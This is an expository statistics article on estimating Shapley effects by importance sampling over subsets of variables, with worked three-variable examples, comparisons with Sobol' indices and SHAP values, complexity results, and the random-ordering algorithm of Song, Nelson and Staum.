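# Estimating Shapley Effects by Importance Sampling over Subsets of Variables

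## What a Shapley effect measures and why it needs every subset

A Shapley effect measures how much one input variable contributes to the variation of an output. Engineers compute Shapley effects for simulations with uncertain inputs, and statisticians compute them for data sets, for instance to learn which hospital measurements carry information about a patient's risk of dying. The idea comes from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its members. The calculation for each variable averages over all subsets of the other variables, and the number of subsets doubles with every variable added. With more than about twenty variables, the full calculation is rarely practical, so analysts estimate the average from a sample of subsets.

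### The definition

Let X1 to Xp be the p input variables and Y the output. Suppose that an analyst knows the values of the inputs in some subset U and nothing about the others. The best prediction of Y is then the conditional mean E[Y|X_U]. If this prediction varies a great deal from case to case, the inputs in U explain much of the output. The value of the subset is the share of variance explained:

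v(U) = Var(E[Y|X_U]) / Var(Y)

The empty subset has value 0. The full set has value 1 if the inputs determine Y completely, as in a simulation without noise, and less than 1 in noisy data.

When variable j joins U, the value rises by v(U with j) − v(U), the marginal contribution of j. Its size depends on what U already contains. A variable that repeats information in U adds little. If Y is the product of two independent inputs with mean zero, either input explains nothing alone, and whichever joins second brings the whole of the variance with it. A single marginal contribution is therefore a poor measure of importance, and the Shapley effect averages all of them:

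Sh(j) = sum over all U without j of [v(U with j) − v(U)] / (p × C(p−1, |U|))

Here |U| is the number of variables in U, and C(p−1, |U|) is the number of subsets of that size among the other p−1 variables. In *SHAFF*, a paper on estimating Shapley effects with random forests, Bénard, Biau and colleagues (2021) explain the weight as two nested averages. The inner average is over all subsets of a given size, and the outer one is over the p possible sizes, from 0 to p−1, with each size counted equally. With ten variables, the empty subset has weight 1/10, while each of the 126 subsets of size four has weight 1/1,260.

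Lloyd Shapley derived this average in 1953 from four requirements, which *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) restates for variables. The shares must add up to the value of the full set. Two variables that add the same amount to every subset must get the same share, and a variable that never adds anything must get zero. If two value functions are summed, their shares must sum as well. This average is the only rule that meets all four requirements, but they leave the definition of value open. Art Owen chose explained variance in 2014, for independent inputs. Song, Nelson and Staum (2016), in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis*, extended the measure to dependent inputs and named it the Shapley effect. *Variance Allocation and Shapley Value* (2016) traces a similar rule in regression analysis to Lindeman and colleagues in 1980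 and Kruskal in 1987, neither of whom mentioned Shapley.

### Why dependent inputs make the measure attractive

The older tools for this job are the Sobol' indices. The first-order index of a variable is the variance it explains alone, v(j). The total index is the variance that all the other inputs together leave unexplained. When the inputs are independent, the variance of Y splits uniquely into one part for each variable and one for each interaction. First-order indices leave out the interactions, so they sum to at most the variance. Total indices count each interaction once for every variable in it, so they sum to at least the variance, as *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (2020) explains for both indices. A variable's Shapley effect lies between its first-order and total indices because it includes an equal share of each interaction the variable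 takes part in, and the Shapley effects sum to exactly the variance.

The variance no longer splits this way when the inputs are dependent. Statisticians have generalised the decomposition to cover this case, but Owen and Prieur point to two defects in the resulting importance measures. The generalisation requires a condition on the joint distribution that fails even for correlated Gaussian variables, and it can give a variable negative importance, so that an input with no influence ranks above one that matters.

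Shapley effects exist whenever the output has finite variance. They cannot be negative, because each is an average of contributions to the variance that the best prediction explains, and extra information never lowers that variance. They sum to v of the full set.

### A worked example

Take Y = X1 + X2 + X3, where the inputs are jointly Gaussian with variance 1, X1 and X2 have a correlation of 0.5, and X3 is independent of both. The variance of Y is 3 + 2 × 0.5 = 4.

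If X1 is known, the best guess of X2 is half of X1, so the best prediction of Y is 1.5 × X1. This prediction has variance 2.25, so v(1) = 2.25/4 = 0.5625. By symmetry, v(2) is the same. X3 gives no information about the others, so v(3) = 1/4 = 0.25. X1 and X2 together explain all the variance except the part due to X3, so v(12) = 0.75. Because X3 is independent of X1 and X2, its value adds to theirs, which gives v(13) = v(23) = 0.5625 + 0.25 = 0.8125 and v(123) = 1.

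The Shapley effect of X1 needs four marginal contributions:

| Already known | Value before | Value after X1 joins | Marginal contribution | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0.5625 | 0.5625 | 1/3 | 0.1875 |
| X2 | 0.5625 | 0.75 | 0.1875 | 1/6 | 0.03125 |
| X3 | 0.25 | 0.8125 | 0.5625 | 1/6 | 0.09375 |
| X2 and X3 | 0.8125 | 1 | 0.1875 | 1/3 | 0.0625 |

The products sum to 0.375. X2 has the same effect by symmetry. X3 adds 0.25 to every subset, so its effect is 0.25, and the three effects sum to 1. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) derives a general formula for this model, and these numbers agree with it.

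The first-order Sobol' indices are 0.5625, 0.5625 and 0.25, which sum to 1.375. The total indices are 0.1875, 0.1875 and 0.25, which sum to 0.625. Neither sum is 1 because either X1 or X2 can explain the same 0.375 share of the variance. The first-order indices count this share twice, the total indices omit it, and the Shapley effects split it equally between X1 and X2.

With a correlation of −0.5 the order reverses, with the first-order indices summing to 0.75 and the total indices to 1.25. In both cases each Shapley effect lies between the variable's two Sobol' indices or equals them, but Iooss and Prieur show that this does not always hold. In the model Y = X1 + X2 × X3 with unit variances, the Shapley effect of X3 exceeds both of its Sobol' indices when the correlation between X1 and X3 is between about 0.655 and 0.775.

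Because Shapley effects share credit between correlated inputs, an input that the model never uses can get a positive effect. Iooss and Prieur also consider Y = X1 with an unused second input X2. If the correlation between the two inputs is ρ, X2 gets an effect of ρ²/2, or 0.125 when ρ = 0.5. Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose. Bénard and colleagues distinguish finding a small set of variables that predicts well from finding all the variables related to the output. For the first aim, an analyst should drop one of two near-duplicate inputs, but Shapley effects do not show which one. For the second aim, both inputs should get credit, as they do with Shapley effects.

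### Counting the subsets

Each variable's average has 2^(p−1) terms, one for each subset of the other variables. These averages share subset values. For example, v(12) is used in the calculations for X1, X2 and X3. Computing all p effects requires 2^p subset values, though the empty subset needs no evaluation. There are 1,024 values for ten variables, 32,768 for fifteen and about a billion for thirty. If each evaluation of v(U) takes a second, the computation takes 17 minutes, nine hours and 34 years, respectively.

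Computing each marginal contribution afresh for every ordering of the variables repeats a great deal of work. In *Computing Shapley Effects for Sensitivity Analysis*, Plischke, Rabitti and Borgonovo (2020) show that the orderings of ten variables involve about 36 million marginal contributions, built from just 1,023 distinct non-empty subsets. Their own method computes the value of each subset once. They consider it usable for up to about twenty inputs, provided that running the model takes virtually no time.

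That condition often fails. In a simulation study, one evaluation of v(U) may need thousands of model runs. In a data analysis, it may mean fitting a new prediction model to the variables in U. Even for ordinary linear regression, exact computation takes around 2^p separate regressions, according to *Efficient Shapley Performance Attribution for Least-Squares Regression* (2023). Owen and Prieur give an explicit formula for every term when the model is linear and the inputs are Gaussian, but the terms must still be summed over all subsets. In *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values*, Williamson and Feng (2020) analysed intensive-care records with 37 variables, for which the full sum would need some 137 billion fitted models.

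### SHAP values: the same average for a single prediction

Most readers who know Shapley values from machine learning know them as SHAP values, which Lundberg and Lee introduced under that name in 2017. A SHAP value explains one prediction instead of the variance over a whole population. For a model f and a case x, the value of a subset U becomes the model's expected output given the inputs in U, E[f(X)|X_U = x_U]. The weights and the averaging are unchanged. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) discusses both explaining predictions and explaining variance. Štrumbelj and Kononenko published earlier work on single predictions in 2014, the same year as Owen's paper on variance.

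The three-variable example shows how far SHAP values can differ from Shapley effects. When X1 = 2 and the other two inputs are 0, Y is 2, against an overall mean of 0. The SHAP values are 2.5 for X1, −0.5 for X2 and 0 for X3, which sum to the difference between the prediction and the mean. SHAP values are often negative, which Shapley effects can never be. X2 gets a negative value here because its actual value, 0, is lower than the 1 we would expect given X1 = 2.

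Averaging SHAP values does not give Shapley effects either. With the conditional definition above, each variable's signed SHAP values average to zero over the population. Their variance also differs from the Shapley effect. For X1 in the example, it is 0.328 of the variance of Y, not 0.375. The explained variance v(U) is the variance of the SHAP value function over the population, divided by Var(Y). Shapley effects take this variance for each subset and then average over subsets, whereas SHAP values average over subsets first. Practitioners often use the mean absolute SHAP value as a global measure, but in simulations with 200 variables, Williamson and Feng found that it tracked the true population importance less closely than direct estimates did.

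Many SHAP programs fill in the unknown inputs from their overall distribution, as if they were independent of the known ones. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) call this the interventional version, as opposed to the conditional one, in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*. In the example, it would give X1 a value of 2 and X2 a value of 0.

These differences matter little for sampling. Both definitions of v require 2^p subset values, and SHAP requires a new set of them for each prediction being explained. A good way of choosing subsets for one problem may also work for the other, so some methods for Shapley effects began as methods for SHAP values.

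### How hard exact computation is

An algorithm that can only query v one subset at a time must, in general, query every subset to get an exact answer. Each subset's value has a non-zero weight in the formula, so a value left unqueried can change the answer. *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* (2023) notes this requirement and credits Deng and Papadimitriou with proving that the problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for a huge class of problems believed to have none.

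The sharper results, proved mainly for SHAP values, concern models whose internal structure the algorithm can use. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, showed that with independent inputs, computing SHAP values is exactly as hard as computing the model's mean output. Because the Shapley weights depend only on subset size, the formula needs only the sum of v over all subsets of each size, and their proof obtains these sums without listing the subsets. For inputs that are either 0 or 1, it replaces each input's probability r of being 1 with (r+z)/(1+z). The model's mean under these altered probabilities, multiplied by (1+z)^p, is a polynomial in z whose coefficients are the required sums, so computing the mean for p+1 different values of z recovers them all.

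The computation is therefore easy for linear regression and decision trees when the inputs are independent. For logistic regression with independent inputs, Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that it is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a difficult puzzle, whereas NP-hardness concerns whether a solution exists. The computation is #P-hard even for trivial models if the inputs follow a naive Bayes distribution, in which a single hidden category accounts for all the dependence. It is also #P-hard if the analyst treats a finite data set as the whole population.

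Marzouk and colleagues found that this last difficulty comes from the conditional definition. On a finite data set, conditional SHAP values for a decision tree are NP-hard to compute, while interventional ones take polynomial time, meaning that the time grows as a power of the problem's size. Shapley effects also use conditional expectations, so these theorems suggest that they may be equally hard to compute. The theorems don't prove this, because none of them is about explained variance.

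*Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) argues that approximating every Shapley value to within a constant factor is NP-hard in many settings. The argument compares a value function that is zero everywhere with one that is non-zero on a hidden subset, which an algorithm could find only by searching. This argument doesn't apply to explained variance, which never falls when a variable is added, so evaluating the full set once would distinguish the two cases. Even so, an estimate of a very small effect can have a small absolute error but a large relative error.

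Some special structures do escape the exponential cost:

- **Additive models with independent inputs.** If Y is a sum of separate functions of each input, the effect of a variable is the variance of its own term divided by Var(Y).
- **Pairwise structure.** Deng and Papadimitriou (1994), in *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts*, studied games in which a subset's value is the total of the weights on the pairs inside it, and found the Shapley value always easy to compute. Each member gets half the weight of every pair it belongs to. Explained variance has this form, with an extra term for each single variable, when the inputs are independent and no interaction involves more than two of them.
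- **Independent blocks.** If the inputs fall into groups that are independent of one another, and the output is a sum of one function per group, each group is a separate small problem. Thirty variables in six such blocks of five need 192 subset values instead of a billion.
- **Certain Gaussian process models.** A Gaussian process is a flexible regression method that produces a distribution over functions. Mohammadi, Muandet and colleagues, in *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes*, treat a variety that splits its prediction into uncorrelated parts, one for each subset of variables. The parts are built from products of one-variable functions, so a recursion can sum them without listing the subsets. The cost grows with the square of p, for single predictions and for a variance-based global measure.

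All of these require the analyst to know or impose a structure that real data may not have. Without such a structure, analysts usually use sampling.

### Two sources of error

An estimate based on sampled subsets can be wrong because it leaves most subsets out. It can also be wrong because v(U) is itself only an estimate for the subsets it includes. Williamson and Feng separate the two explicitly. Let n be the number of data observations and K the number of sampled subsets. For large samples, and under technical conditions on the fitted models, the variance of an estimated effect is approximately

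A/n + B/K

A/n is the error that would remain if the analyst evaluated every subset using the n observations. B/K is the error that would remain if the analyst knew v(U) perfectly but evaluated only K subsets. Once B/K is well below A/n, more subsets barely reduce the error, and only more data will help. The choice of which subsets to draw affects B but not A. This limits every sampling scheme, including importance sampling, which draws some subsets more often than others and reweights the results.

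The formula also assumes that the estimates of v(U) converge to the true values as the data grow, and shortcuts can violate this assumption. According to Bénard and colleagues, the usual choice is between fitting a new model for every sampled subset, which is accurate but slow, and deriving all the subset values from a single model, which is fast but often biased when inputs are dependent. A common shortcut, the interventional one, ignores the dependence between known and unknown inputs. If Y = X1 and an unused input has correlation 0.5 with X1, this shortcut yields effects of 1 and 0 instead of the correct 0.875 and 0.125, and drawing more subsets does not reduce the error.

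Simulation studies face a similar problem when the simulator is slow and the analyst replaces it with a fast approximation fitted to a limited number of runs. Iooss and Prieur tried this on the Ishigami function, a standard three-input test case, with approximations fitted to 50, 100 and 200 runs, which explained 78, 88 and 98 percent of the output's variation respectively. The best approximation gave satisfactory estimates of the Shapley effects, but accuracy fell rapidly with the poorer ones, even though the approximation was fast enough to evaluate about 82,000 times.

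## How importance sampling replaces the full sum

Importance sampling estimates a long sum from a random selection of its terms. The analyst divides each drawn term by the probability of drawing it, which corrects for drawing some terms more often than others.

### The estimator

Call w(U) = 1/(p × C(p−1, |U|)) the target weight of subset U. The Shapley effect of variable j is then a plain sum, over all subsets U without j, of the terms

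t(U) = w(U) × [v(U with j) − v(U)]

To estimate the sum, the analyst first chooses a sampling law q, which assigns each subset a probability q(U). The next step is to draw K subsets independently from q, allowing repeats, and to evaluate v with and without j for each. The estimate is the average of the rescaled terms:

estimate = (1/K) × sum over the K draws of t(U)/q(U)

Each rescaled term is the marginal contribution multiplied by the importance weight w(U)/q(U). If the sampling probability q(U) is twice the target weight w(U), the marginal contribution from each draw of U is halved.

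Pollmann and Staudacher (2026) describe this estimator for the Shapley value and related measures in *On Importance Sampling and Multilinear Extensions for Approximating Shapley Values*. They build on a sampling scheme by Benati, López-Blázquez and Puerto (2018), in *A stochastic approach to some values in cooperative games*. The formula is older, and survey statisticians know it as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026) make this connection in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*.

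The proof that it is unbiased takes one line. A single draw produces subset U with probability q(U), and contributes t(U)/q(U) when it does, so its expected value is

sum of q(U) × t(U)/q(U) = sum of t(U) = Sh(j)

Each sampled term is divided by the probability of drawing its subset, so that probability cancels in the expected value, which equals the full sum. An average of K such terms has the same expected value, so the estimate is right on average for any K, even K = 1.

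The cancellation fails for any subset that q never draws, because its term drops out of the sum. The support condition is therefore that q(U) may be zero only where t(U) is zero. In the three-variable example of the previous section, the effect of X1 is 0.375, and half of it comes from the empty subset. If q never draws the empty subset, the estimate is 0.1875 on average, regardless of the number of draws. An analyst can rarely tell that a marginal contribution is zero without evaluating it, so it is safest to give every subset a positive probability.

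The variance of the estimate is

(1/K) × [sum of t(U)²/q(U) − Sh(j)²]

The expression in brackets is the variance of a single draw, written as the mean of the square minus the square of the mean. The sampling law q affects only the sum of t(U)²/q(U), which becomes large when a large term t(U) has a small probability q(U). This all assumes that v(U) is known exactly.

### Four laws compared

The four terms for X1 are 0.1875 for the empty subset, 0.03125 for X2, 0.09375 for X3, and 0.0625 for X2 and X3 together. A sum of four terms doesn't need sampling, but the arithmetic is the same for a sum of a billion. The last column of the table shows how many draws are needed to put the estimate within a chosen distance of the true value 95 percent of the time, using a formula from Benati and colleagues based on the normal approximation. For a distance of 0.02, the number of draws is the variance per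 draw multiplied by (1.96/0.02)².

| Sampling law | q(nothing) | q(X2) | q(X3) | q(X2 and X3) | Variance per draw | Draws for ±0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0547 | 526 |
| Shapley weights | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.0352 | 338 |
| Proportional to the terms | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.25 | 0.167 | 0 | 1 |
| Bad guess | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 5,861 |

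Under uniform sampling, each draw gives four times one term of the sum, so the possible values are 0.75, 0.125, 0.375 and 0.25. When the sampling probabilities equal the Shapley weights, every importance weight is 1 and the estimate is a plain average of marginal contributions, each either 0.5625 or 0.1875. These values are closer together, and the variance is about a third lower.

Under the law proportional to the terms, every draw returns 0.375. The empty subset, for example, gives 0.1875/0.5. This law minimizes the variance. The sum of t(U)²/q(U) is the mean square of |t(U)|/q(U) under q. A mean square is never smaller than the squared mean, which here is the square of the sum of all |t(U)|. The two are equal only when |t(U)|/q(U) is the same for every subset, so the best law is proportional to |t(U)|. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*,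 credit this choice to Kahn and Marshall. Marginal contributions to explained variance are never negative, so the minimum sampling variance for a Shapley effect is zero.

The bad guess assigns a probability of only 0.05 to the empty subset, which contributes the largest term. Drawing the empty subset gives an estimate of 3.75, ten times the true effect, while drawing the other three subsets gives 0.625, 0.208 and 0.139. The estimator is still unbiased, but its variance is eleven times the variance under the uniform distribution.

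### The best law requires the answer

Computing the best probabilities requires dividing each term by the sum of all the terms, but that sum is the Shapley effect, the quantity being estimated. Every practical method therefore uses a guess at these probabilities, which may come from the structure of the formula, a fitted model such as a random forest, or a pilot run.

*Probably Approximate Shapley Fairness with Applications in Machine Learning* (2022) derives the best sampling distribution among those that depend only on subset size. The probability of each size is proportional to the root mean square of the marginal contributions at that size, so the analyst needs p root mean squares instead of 2^(p−1) marginal contributions. In the example, sizes 0, 1 and 2 get probabilities of 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16, and the variance per draw is 0.011, a third of the variance under the Shapley weights. Some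 variance remains because the subsets {X2} and {X3} have the same size but very different marginal contributions.

Importance sampling is often introduced as a way to reduce variance, and Pollmann and Staudacher note that with a properly chosen law it never does worse than ordinary sampling. This is true because the analyst could always choose the ordinary law. A badly chosen law can still do worse, as the last row of the table shows.

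Owen (2018) describes a safeguard called a defensive mixture in the lecture slides *Monte Carlo*. The analyst makes a fixed share of the draws from the target weights and the rest from the guess, and uses the mixed probability as q(U). If the share is one half, no importance weight can exceed 2. Mixing the bad guess half and half with the Shapley weights cuts its variance from 0.61 to 0.09. The same mixture applied to the best law raises its variance from zero to 0.009, a small increase in this example. The mixture seems worthwhile for anyone unsure of the guess, although 0.09 is still more than twice the variance of the Shapley weights alone.

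### One set of draws for all the variables

Each draw so far requires two evaluations and helps estimate the effect of only one variable. With many variables, we can instead evaluate single subsets and use each value for every effect, because v(U) enters the effect of variable j with a positive coefficient if U contains j and a negative one if it does not. Liu and colleagues use this approach.

The saving comes with higher variance. For X1, the positive terms sum to 0.78125 and the negative ones to −0.40625. Together they add up to 0.375, as they should, but their absolute values add up to 1.1875. The best sampling distribution for this form therefore has a variance per draw of 1.1875² − 0.375² = 1.27, which is 36 times the variance from drawing marginal contributions by Shapley weight. Even if every term is known, the variance can't be zero, because some draws return a positive number and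 others a negative one.

The usual remedy is to subtract a surrogate, a simple function that approximates v and has Shapley values that are easy to compute exactly. Sampling then estimates only the remainder. Liu and colleagues show that the sampling law and the surrogate together determine the leading part of the error for a wide range of estimators, including some whose designers never mention a surrogate.

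### How many draws

The standard error of the estimate is the standard deviation of a single draw divided by √K, where K is the number of draws. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many draws, and gaining one more correct decimal place takes a hundred times as many.

The number of subsets does not appear in this formula, so it matters only if it changes the variance per draw, which is bounded under the Shapley weights. Every marginal contribution to explained variance lies between 0 and 1, so its square is no larger than itself. The mean square is therefore at most the mean, Sh(j), and the variance per draw is at most Sh(j) × (1 − Sh(j)), which never exceeds 1/4. So 2,401 draws are enough to estimate one effect to within ±0.02, whether there are thirty variables or three hundred.

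A worked example from Benati and colleagues reaches this limit. An odd number p of voters decide by majority, and a subset has value 1 if it contains more than half of them and 0 otherwise. A voter's marginal contribution is 1 if exactly half of the others have already joined, and 0 otherwise. Under the Shapley weights, it is 1 with probability 1/p, so the effect is 1/p and the variance per draw is (p−1)/p². With 101 voters, the effect is 0.0099 and 1,000 draws give a standard error of 0.003, a relative error of about a third.

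Under the uniform law there is no such limit. Pollmann and Staudacher treat this law as the natural baseline because the value function alone gives no reason to prefer one subset to another. They also point out that it works poorly for Shapley values, because the smallest and largest subsets have the largest target weights but are so few that uniform sampling seldom draws one. This hardly matters with three variables, but suppose Y is the sum of 20 independent inputs with equal variances. Every marginal contribution is 0.05, so a single draw by Shapley weight gives the exact answer. Under the uniform law, the variance per draw is 6.9. Reducing the standard error to 0.005, a tenth of the effect, would take about 278,000 draws, more than half the number of terms in the full sum.

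### When a few weights dominate

In the 20-variable example, subsets containing at most two or at least seventeen of the other 19 variables have 30 percent of the target weight, but fewer than one in a thousand uniform draws selects one of them. About seven in ten samples of 500 draws contain none, and their estimates tend to be around 0.035 instead of 0.05. In the rare sample that includes the empty subset, that one draw has an importance weight of about 26,000 and adds 2.6 to the estimate, even though a Shapley effect cannot exceed 1.

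Statisticians call this weight degeneracy. Owen gives the example of estimating the chance that a ten-step software project would take more than 70 days. Ordinary simulation produced such a delay only twice in 10,000 runs, so he quadrupled the average length of every step and reweighted the results. One of the 10,000 draws then had 43 percent of the total weight.

The usual check is the effective sample size. The analyst divides each importance weight by the total, so that the weights sum to 1, and computes

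effective sample size = 1 / (sum of the squared normalised weights)

This equals K when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single draw has all the weight. In Owen's project it was 4.9. A stricter version, 1 divided by the largest normalised weight, depends only on the most heavily weighted draw, as Mousavi and Elvira (2026) explain in *Beyond Effective Sample Size*. For Owen's project, that would be about 2.3.

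A low effective sample size is a good reason to look at the weights, but effective sample size is a poor way to rank sampling laws. The formula uses only the weights and ignores the marginal contributions they multiply. For 100 draws in the three-variable example, it gives about 100 for the Shapley weights, 90 for the uniform law, 75 for the zero-variance law and 32 for the bad guess, so the zero-variance law ranks below the uniform law. When Owen lengthened only the four steps that determined the project's finishing date, 200,000 draws had an effective sample size of 7,470, under 4 percent of the total, but the variance was about 1,200 times lower than with ordinary simulation. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) describes the formula as an approximation to a more reasonable but intractable measure.

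A more serious weakness is that the check cannot detect subsets missing from the sample. Suppose an analyst makes 20 draws from the bad law in the table. With probability 0.36, none is the empty subset. The estimate then averages about 0.20, roughly half the true effect, and the standard error computed from the draws is about 0.024, although the true standard error is 0.17. The effective sample size is usually above 9, whereas a single draw of the empty subset would have lowered it to about 6 or 7. Both the standard error and the effective sample size look better because the sample missed the most important term.

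Mousavi and Elvira found similar behaviour when they tested a target distribution with five separate peaks. The effective sample size was 79 percent of the number of draws when five sampling distributions each covered a different peak, and still 73 percent when all five covered the same one. Chatterjee and Diaconis make a related criticism of the variance estimated from the sample, which they consider inherently unreliable for deciding whether an importance-sampling estimate has converged.

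For Shapley effects, a further check is to average the importance weights before normalisation, which takes almost no extra computation. Because the target weights sum to 1, this average should be about 1 over the draws. In the samples of 20 that miss the empty subset, it is about 0.7. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that, in a fairly general setting, the number of draws needed is roughly exp(D), where D is the mean logarithm of the importance weight under the target weights. With far fewer draws than that, the average importance weight is likely to fall well short of 1. The theorem is less useful for planning a study, because Owen calculates that a 95 percent guarantee based on it would take more than 6.5 trillion times exp(D) draws.

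### Importance sampling over input values

Engineers also estimate Shapley effects by applying importance sampling to the input values rather than to subsets of variables. In *Shapley effect estimation in reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, Demange-Chryst, Bachoc and Morio (2022) study which inputs make a simulated system fail. Their output is 1 if the system fails and 0 otherwise. When failures are rare, ordinary simulation produces too few of them to estimate any v(U) well. They therefore draw the input values from a density g concentrated where failures occur, and multiply each result by f/g, where f is the real density of the inputs.

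The algebra is the same, and so is the obstacle, since computing the best density for estimating the probability of failure (f restricted to the failure region) requires that same probability. But here the sampling is over the values of the inputs, which improves the estimate of v(U) for a given subset but does not help with choosing subsets. Demange-Chryst and colleagues either evaluate every subset or draw orderings of the variables uniformly at random.

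## Drawing random orderings of the variables

The simplest way to draw subsets by their Shapley weights is to shuffle the variables. For each variable j, the analyst takes the variables before it in the shuffled order as the subset U. This draws each subset with probability equal to its Shapley weight, so every importance weight equals 1.

### Why a shuffle produces the Shapley weights

In a random ordering of p variables, j is equally likely to land in any of the p positions. The number of variables before it is therefore equally likely to be 0, 1, and so on up to p−1. Given that number, every set of that many other variables is equally likely to come first. The probability that the variables before j are exactly those in U is 1/p × 1/C(p−1, |U|), which is the target weight w(U). It follows that the Shapley effect is also an average over all p! orderings:

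Sh(j) = (1/p!) × sum over all orderings of [v(variables before j, with j) − v(variables before j)]

The three-variable example from the first section, in which X1 and X2 have a correlation of 0.5, has six orderings. Each row of the table gives the variables' marginal contributions when they join in one of these orders.

| Ordering | X1 | X2 | X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1, X2, X3 | 0.5625 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
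| X1, X3, X2 | 0.5625 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| X3, X1, X2 | 0.5625 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| X2, X1, X3 | 0.1875 | 0.5625 | 0.25 |
| X2, X3, X1 | 0.1875 | 0.5625 | 0.25 |
| X3, X2, X1 | 0.1875 | 0.5625 | 0.25 |

The column averages are 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25, the same effects as before.

### The algorithm

Castro and colleagues proposed averaging over a random sample of orderings in 2009. Song, Nelson and Staum adapted the idea to Shapley effects in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis*. Their algorithm runs as follows:

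1. Set a running total of zero for each variable.
2. Shuffle the variables.
3. Start from the empty subset, whose value is 0. Add the variables one at a time in the shuffled order, evaluating v after each addition.
4. After each addition, subtract the previous value from the new one and add the difference to the total of the variable that has just joined.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for m orderings, then divide each total by m.

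Consecutive marginal contributions in an ordering share a value. For example, the value of the first two variables together is used to compute the marginal contributions of both the second variable and the third. *Variance reduction for estimation of Shapley effects and adaptation to unknown input* (Broto, Bachoc and Depecker, 2018) points out that this halves the number of evaluations. The values of the empty and full sets are the same for every ordering, so each ordering needs p−1 new evaluations and gives one marginal contribution for every variable. With 30 variables, 500 orderings take 14,500 evaluations. SAGE, a method that divides a prediction model's accuracy among its variables, samples orderings in the same way.

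The differences along every ordering add up to v of the full set, so the estimated effects do too, however few orderings the analyst draws. But the errors in different effects are not independent. In the table, when X1's contribution rises from one ordering to another, X2's falls by the same amount. The difference between their contributions is 0.375 in half the orderings and −0.375 in the other half. Its variance is 0.141, twice what it would be if the two estimates were independent. Separate standard errors for two correlated variables can therefore make their ranking look more certain than it is.

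### Estimating subset values by nested simulation

So far we have assumed that the analyst can look up v(U). In a simulation study, v(U) is an average over the input distribution, and estimating it requires running the model. Song and colleagues assume that the analyst knows this distribution and can draw some of the inputs conditionally on the values of the others.

Their algorithm works with the variance that remains instead of the variance explained. Let r(U) be the share of the output's variance left over when the analyst knows every input except those in U:

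r(U) = E[Var(Y|X_−U)] / Var(Y)

Here X_−U denotes the inputs outside U. The share r is 1 minus the value v of the complement of U, so adding j to U raises r by j's marginal contribution to the variables after it in the ordering. Reversing a random ordering gives an equally likely ordering, so r and v lead to the same Shapley effects.

To estimate r(U), the analyst draws values for the inputs outside U, then draws the inputs in U several times given those values, runs the model each time and computes the variance of the outputs. Three sample sizes control the procedure:

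- **N_i**, the inner sample, is the number of runs behind each conditional variance.
- **N_o**, the outer sample, is the number of conditional variances averaged for each subset.
- **N_v** is the number of separate runs used to estimate Var(Y).

The total cost, as Iooss and Prieur give it, is

N_v + m × (p−1) × N_o × N_i

model runs. The remaining variance suits small inner samples. A sample variance computed from three outputs is right on average. Estimating the explained variance directly would mean comparing averages of three outputs, and the noise in those averages would inflate the variance between them.

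When p is small, the analyst can go through all p! orderings instead of drawing some at random. This quickly becomes impractical as p grows. Ten inputs have 3,628,800 orderings, which would need 98 million model runs even with N_o = 1 and N_i = 3. Broto and colleagues report that the sum over all orderings took more than ten minutes for ten inputs in a linear Gaussian model, even though a formula gives each subset value immediately in that model.

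### Many orderings, few runs for each

Song and colleagues recommend setting N_o = 1 and N_i = 3 and drawing as many orderings as the budget allows, rather than estimating each subset value accurately before moving on to the next ordering.

Broto and colleagues give a simple proof that N_o = 1 is best, provided that the estimates of the subset values are unbiased and independent. Let S be the variance of a marginal contribution from one ordering to another, and T the variance that simulation noise adds when N_o = 1. The variance of the estimated effect is then

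(S + T/N_o) / m

If the budget fixes the product m × N_o at C, this equals (S × N_o + T)/C. A larger outer sample size N_o leaves the noise term T/C unchanged and increases the other term, S × N_o/C, because drawing a new ordering averages out both kinds of variation, while rerunning an old one averages out only the noise.

In the three-variable example, S for X1 is 0.035. Because the outputs are Gaussian, an estimate of a remaining variance from three inner runs has a standard deviation as large as the variance itself, so T is about 0.217. An accuracy of ±0.02 then requires about 2,430 orderings, compared with 338 draws when the subset values are exact. These orderings take 14,600 model runs, not counting those for Var(Y). Raising N_o to 10 cuts the number of orderings to about 550 but raises the number of runs to about 33,000.

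Going through all the orderings with a large N_o also yields first-order and total Sobol' indices, because these are the values at the two ends of each ordering. Iooss and Prieur warn that the recommended setting, random orderings with N_o = 1, does not estimate these indices accurately.

### How the method performs in tests

Iooss and Prieur first checked the algorithm on a linear model with three Gaussian inputs, two of which had a correlation of 0.9. As they increased the number of random orderings from 50 to 10,000, the estimates converged to the exact effects. On the Ishigami function with correlated inputs, for which no exact values were available, random orderings gave results that matched those from all six possible orderings, at 730,000 runs for each method.

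Their more demanding test is an industrial case, the ultrasonic inspection of a weld. The program that simulates it has eleven uncertain inputs: four elastic coefficients and the correlated grain orientations in seven regions of the metal. They had time for only 500 runs of the simulator, so they fitted a Gaussian process to those runs and used it in place of the simulator. They drew 10,000 orderings, which required about 300,000 evaluations of the fitted process.

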